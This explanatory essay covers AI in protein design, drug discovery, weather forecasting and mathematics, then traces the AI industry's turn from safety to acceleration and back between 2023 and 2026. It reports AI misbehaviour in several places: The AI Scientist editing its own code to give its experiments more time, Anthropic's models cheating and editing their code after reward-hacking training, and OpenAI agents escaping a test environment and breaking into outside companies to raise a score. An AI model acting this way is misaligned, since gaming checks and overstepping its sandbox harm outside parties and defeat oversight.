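A protein is a chain of amino acids drawn from 20 common kinds, so a model can generate one much as it generates text. There are $20^{1000}$, or about $10^{1301}$, possible chains of 1,000 amino acids. Profluent's *Editing the Human Genome with AI* notes that one misplaced change can stop a Cas9 protein from working. Profluent started with ProGen2, a model trained on more than a billion natural protein sequences. It then searched 26.2 trillion letters of microbial DNA for CRISPR operons, which are clusters of genes that work together. It found more than one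 million and trained ProGen2 further on them. The model generated millions of candidates, and the company tested a selection in human cells.

OpenCRISPR-1, the best of these, differs from SpCas9, the standard natural editor, by 403 mutations. Benaich and Chalmers credited it with "the best editing performance". Its advantage is mainly precision. According to the review *Strategies and mechanisms of precision genome engineering*, it edits the intended sites about as well as SpCas9 but makes almost 95% fewer edits at known unintended sites.

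Checking only known sites could miss errors elsewhere. Nature published the work on 30 July 2025 as *Design of highly functional genome editors by modelling CRISPR-Cas sequences* (Ruffolo, Nayfach and colleagues, 2025). Profluent then announced that a search of the whole genome had also found fewer unintended cuts. A laboratory test suggested that the new proteins might provoke weaker immune reactions than SpCas9. These results are the company's own and come from the laboratory rather than from patients. *Beyond GMOs*, a review of gene-edited crops, describes a plant editor that another team built from Profluent's protein.

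Some drugs designed with the help of AI have got much further. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had beaten a placebo in two Phase 3 trials, the large trials that companies run before seeking approval. Nimbus Therapeutics had discovered the drug using Schrödinger software that relies heavily on physical simulation as well as machine learning, so zasocitinib counts as AI-designed only in a broad sense. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for a lung disease, is a clearer example because AI helped choose both the protein to target and the molecule. Its Phase 2 results in 2025 were promising, but the trial had only 71 patients. Both drugs were in development before AlphaFold 3 existed, so they are weak evidence about the newer models that Benaich and Chalmers featured.

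### Aurora and the weather

Conventional weather forecasting divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves physics equations for each cell. Aurora, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, learned from more than a million hours of weather and climate data. It converts different kinds of measurements into one three-dimensional picture of the atmosphere, predicts how that picture will change, and translates the result back into quantities such as temperature and wind. Its developers can adapt it to other tasks with a little more training. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) reports that Aurora performed at the level of the best available systems in forecasting fine-grained weather, the paths of tropical cyclones, waves at sea and air pollution.

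Benaich and Chalmers say Aurora is 5,000 times as fast as the Integrated Forecasting System, a leading numerical model. That comparison covers the time needed to make a forecast, not the time needed to train Aurora. Aurora was trained partly on numerical forecasts and climate simulations, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon. Each new forecast also starts from an estimate of the current weather that a conventional system makes from observations. Aurora could therefore replace much of the daily calculation, but not the whole forecasting system.

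Aurora also gave only one forecast at a time, whereas forecasters want many so they can see how uncertain the outlook is. Its developers expected this ability to be easy to add, and *Xaurora* (2026) has since adapted the model to generate a range of possible forecasts.

### Generators and checkers

Benaich and Chalmers' best examples in mathematics paired a model that proposes ideas with a program that tests them. Because the program rejects mistakes, the model can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time.

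AlphaGeometry, from Google DeepMind and New York University, solves geometry problems by combining a language model with a program that works out everything that follows from the given facts by fixed rules. If that isn't enough for a proof, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. This splits the triangle into two with matching sides, and the proof follows. The team trained the language model on millions of theorems and proofs that software had generated. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, close to the level of a human gold medallist, while the next best AI system solved 10.

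In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model writes short programs, another program runs and scores them, and the model then tries to improve on the best. One of its successes was on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest number of points that can be chosen from a grid with three positions in each dimension without any three lying on a line, where lines can wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points; the largest previously known had 496. A computer can easily confirm that the set obeys the rule, but that doesn't prove that no larger set exists.

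The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, starts from a template, generates a research idea in machine learning, runs experiments and writes a paper. A language model then reviews the paper, with what the system's makers called near-human accuracy. This check is much weaker than a geometry program's, which rejects any false step, because a language model can accept text that is plausible but wrong. *The AI Scientist* (2024) put the cost at about $15 per paper. Benaich and Chalmers found the sample papers convincing at first glance but flawed on closer reading. The system had also edited its own code to give its experiments more time.

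With the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three papers generated by a successor system to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. Human reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was high enough for acceptance and fulfilled the report's forecast. The other two scored too low. Sakana withdrew the successful paper before publication, as planned, and judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions, and Sakana had chosen the three from a larger set of generated papers, so the result shows only that the system could sometimes produce acceptable minor work.

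By late 2026, AI had gone far beyond the report's examples in mathematics. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with some minus signs in the determinant and none in the permanent. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large table. The proofs show that there is no fast way to compute the permanent using only additions and multiplications, because the number of operations needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

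FunSearch could not have found such a result, because it needs candidates that a program can run and score, and testing candidates cannot rule out every possible method. The pairing that Benaich and Chalmers had highlighted was still useful. Aaronson notes that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Lean can do this for almost any branch of mathematics, whereas AlphaGeometry's checker only handled geometry.

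## From safety warnings to acceleration, 2023 to 2026

The vibe shift that Benaich and Chalmers described was in companies' public statements, not their models' capabilities. In 2023, safety warnings had been prominent.

### The warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs refused. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but no lab paused.

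On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could go badly wrong and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the other signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign.

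According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, the White House's press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only months before its new research plan called for work on existential risk. That October, Benaich (2023) wrote in *State of AI Report 2023* that safety had moved to the centre of AI research for the first time, but that researchers were deeply divided and governments had made little concrete progress together. Air Street Press' *Welcome to the State of AI Report* (2023) named Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the venture investor Marc Andreessen as the leading sceptics.

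### The evidence for a shift

One slide in the 2024 deck sums up the argument in two captions, "2023: AI is dangerous" and "2024: Plz use my app". Air Street Press wrote in its launch newsletter that existential risk had "taken a back seat" because companies were trying to commercialise. Investors in AI companies wrote the report, so they had a stake in that change.

The State of AI Report 2024 uses OpenAI as its main example of the turn from safety to acceleration. On 17 November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled the company removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The full reasons remain unclear, although his critics spoke of secrecy and disagreements over safety. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, intervened. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back with a largely new board. The staff also had money at stake, because the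 crisis endangered a sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Several senior people left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team working on how to control future superhuman systems, went to Anthropic and wrote publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, left to start Safe Superintelligence. In September, the chief technology officer Mira Murati and the research leaders Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph resigned amid reports that OpenAI planned to end the non-profit's control. Leike's departure is good evidence for the claim because he gave safety as his reason, but the September resignations are much weaker evidence because Benaich and Chalmers report no such reason for them.

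They also point to two political developments. One was a shift in the international AI summits. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in the UK in November 2023, the US, the EU, China and others promised to cooperate on identifying risks. After a second summit in Seoul, France, the next host, called its meeting the "AI Action Summit" and wanted to discuss AI's benefits. The other development was in the US, where the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. Both were signs of a changing mood, but neither is evidence about whether companies needed sales.

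### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Most of it gave instructions to government agencies, for example to write cybersecurity standards and study AI's effects on jobs. Its best-known rule required companies to notify the government and share their safety test results if they used more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model. The slide gives the unit as "FLOPS", which usually means operations per second, but the order counted total operations over the training run.

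A common rule of thumb estimates that total as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives $6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13})$, or about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$. Meta's largest model therefore used only about a third of the threshold. Benaich and Chalmers put the limit slightly above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra as well. The rule was aimed at the next generation of models, and even for those it required only disclosure. It did not let the government block a release.

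California's legislature went further with SB 1047, a bill that set safety duties for developers of the largest models and made them liable for certain harms. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, sponsored the bill. After technology companies, investors and prominent Democrats objected, legislators dropped a proposed oversight body and other disputed provisions. Anthropic and Elon Musk supported the amended version, while OpenAI and Meta still opposed it.

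Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He feared it would hold back innovation, and he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Someone who wanted stricter rules could share the second objection, because it concerns which models are dangerous.

OpenAI's opposition is perhaps the best evidence of the shift from safety to acceleration, although the State of AI Report 2024 covers it in the Politics section. Altman asked Congress for licensing in May 2023, and fifteen months later his company opposed a milder state bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal, which is consistent with his testimony, but no federal bill was close to passing.

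### What changed and what did not

Companies sold their products throughout, while their warnings became rarer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and was already charging for it when Altman testified, so sales did not replace warnings as the two captions suggest. Anthropic does not fit the story well, because it supported the amended SB 1047 and gave the UK's safety institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Developers also disclosed more, with their average score on a Stanford transparency index rising from 37 to 58 out of 100 between October 2023 and May 2024.

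Governments were mostly building safety institutions in 2024. The UK had created the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, and the US, Japan and Canada followed. The EU passed its AI Act. Benaich and Chalmers observe that safety remained a bipartisan issue in Congress, and both parties signed up to an AI policy roadmap in May.

Safety research was growing too, particularly interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers $x$ that people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates $x$ into a list of features $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them. In OpenAI's version, leaving out some constants,

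$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training adjusts the weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Because so few features are active at once, many of them correspond to ideas a person can recognise. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

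Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, to test whether they would then cheat in ways they had not been trained to. Some edited their own code when they had access to it, but the worst behaviour appeared in only 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%). The report also found that every proposed defence against misuse prompts had failed.

The US public remained about as worried about AI. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center poll, 51% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 11% were more excited. A year earlier, 52% had been more concerned. These concerns could be about jobs, privacy or other issues, so the poll doesn't measure fear of extinction, but it shows no sign of a popular turn towards acceleration.

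The vibe shift of 2024 was therefore a change in how some companies, investors and politicians talked. The slide's title, "Safetyism to accelerationism", describes that change much better than it describes the whole field.

### Why the tone changed

The State of AI Report 2024 attributes the shift to commercial pressure, and OpenAI certainly needed money. Air Street Press noted that the company had billions in revenue but no path to profit, while the cost of training runs was heading into the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Warnings about extinction probably don't help a company sell office software. But OpenAI also needed money in May 2023, when Altman was warning senators, so commercial pressure explains why a company might want to drop the subject but not why OpenAI did so in 2024.

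The failed removal of Altman helps date the shift from safety to acceleration. The directors who had challenged him lost their influence, and many employees and investors came to associate safety with corporate chaos. Benaich and Chalmers call the episode the start of a backlash against talk of existential risk.

The warnings also became less persuasive because little had gone wrong. The State of AI Report 2024 said that AI's expected effects on elections and employment had not appeared at any scale. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that the language models of the time did not meaningfully change the risk of a biological attack. The 2023 statement, however, was about future models. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had already pointed out that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", and on this view a quiet year is no reassurance.

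Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster with few restraints, believed the warnings were wrong from the start. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Andreessen argued that AI is mathematics and code with no wishes of its own, and that some of the companies asking for regulation wanted protection from competitors. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, added the moral argument that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented. Safety advocates can accept this and still favor delay if the alternative might kill everyone, so the two sides disagree mostly about how likely that is.

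Online supporters of accelerationism called it "effective accelerationism", but its political influence is easier to trace through Andreessen, who backed Donald Trump in July 2024. The Republican platform condemned Biden's order for hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump's running mate, JD Vance, had accused large technology companies of citing safety to obtain rules that would protect them.

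Rivalry with China gave both parties a reason to avoid delay, especially as Chinese models caught up. But fear of China could lead to more state control as well as less regulation. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the rivalry to argue for a government-run AI project with much tighter security.

Commercial pressure probably existed all along. The difference in 2024 seems to have been that the board had lost, no disaster had followed the warnings, and opponents of regulation had found a political party to support them.

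### The turn reaches government

Government policy moved much further towards acceleration in 2025 than it had in 2024. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, his first day back in office. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President Vance told other governments that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The US and the UK declined to sign the summit's declaration. Three days after the speech, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on national security and crime. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept testing models, so their work changed less than the new names suggest.

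The EU slowed down as well. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August. But in November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

Congress was less willing to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and states continued to pass them. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 relied on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It defines a frontier model by the same threshold as Biden's order, $10^{26}$ operations.

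New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits matter because a developer that writes its own safety plan under the California law can also judge for itself whether it has followed the plan.

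### The warnings return

In 2026 the labs began to sound alarmed again. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change to a series of disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. In June, it called for a globally coordinated way to pause, saying Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code and AI might soon build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI called within days for an international body able to slow development.

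On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. In the 2026 edition, Benaich cites an investigation by the evaluators METR and Redwood, which found that about 700 agents took part after receiving tasks that were unintentionally impossible. This was the same kind of cheating seen in Anthropic's 2024 experiment, where it had been rare and confined to the laboratory. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test, so the incident doesn't show how often its ordinary products would do this.

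That month, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. This was a smaller request than the one in the 2023 letter, though this time it came from people building the systems. The safety commentator Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted preparations for a possible slowdown and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

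On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day. Within a week, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

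Amodei's change of mind was the most striking. In January, he still maintained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would continue. On 12 September, he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Altman and Musk agreed the same day, The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

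These calls don't fit easily with a purely commercial account of the vibe shift. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had risen from about $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by late summer, according to Benaich, and their leaders were issuing more warnings over the same period. A critic could object that market leaders gain from rules that hold back challengers. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in that charge, and in the complaint that the labs were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. But self-interest doesn't easily explain why OpenAI paused part of its frontier training after the Hugging Face incident.

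Competition explains why the pauses stayed limited. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a personal blog post, blames the race on market competition and the leading companies' need to pay off their debts. Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does best by racing whatever the others do, even though they would all rather slow down together than all race. The lab leaders' account is slightly different, because they say they would slow down if everyone else did. If that is true, reliable verification might be enough to sustain a slowdown, whereas a real prisoner's dilemma would also require someone to punish cheating. A deal among American labs would still not bind Chinese labs such as Moonshot AI.

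President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen", and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Yet his administration had become more involved in frontier AI than its speeches suggested. Benaich recounts that in June it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which led the company to suspend the models for everyone until 1 July. Although the administration had revoked Biden's reporting rule, in August it set up a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, mainly for reasons of national security.

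The labs have kept some of their September promises. Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, as it explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). There is still no binding limit on the pace of development. Amodei proposed one in a second essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) breaks that essay down into principles for legislation, including outside audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without people.

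The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the newsletter Transformer judged that AI decided few races, but that campaign groups favouring safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. It thought the results made strong AI legislation much more likely, though any bill would still need Trump's signature.
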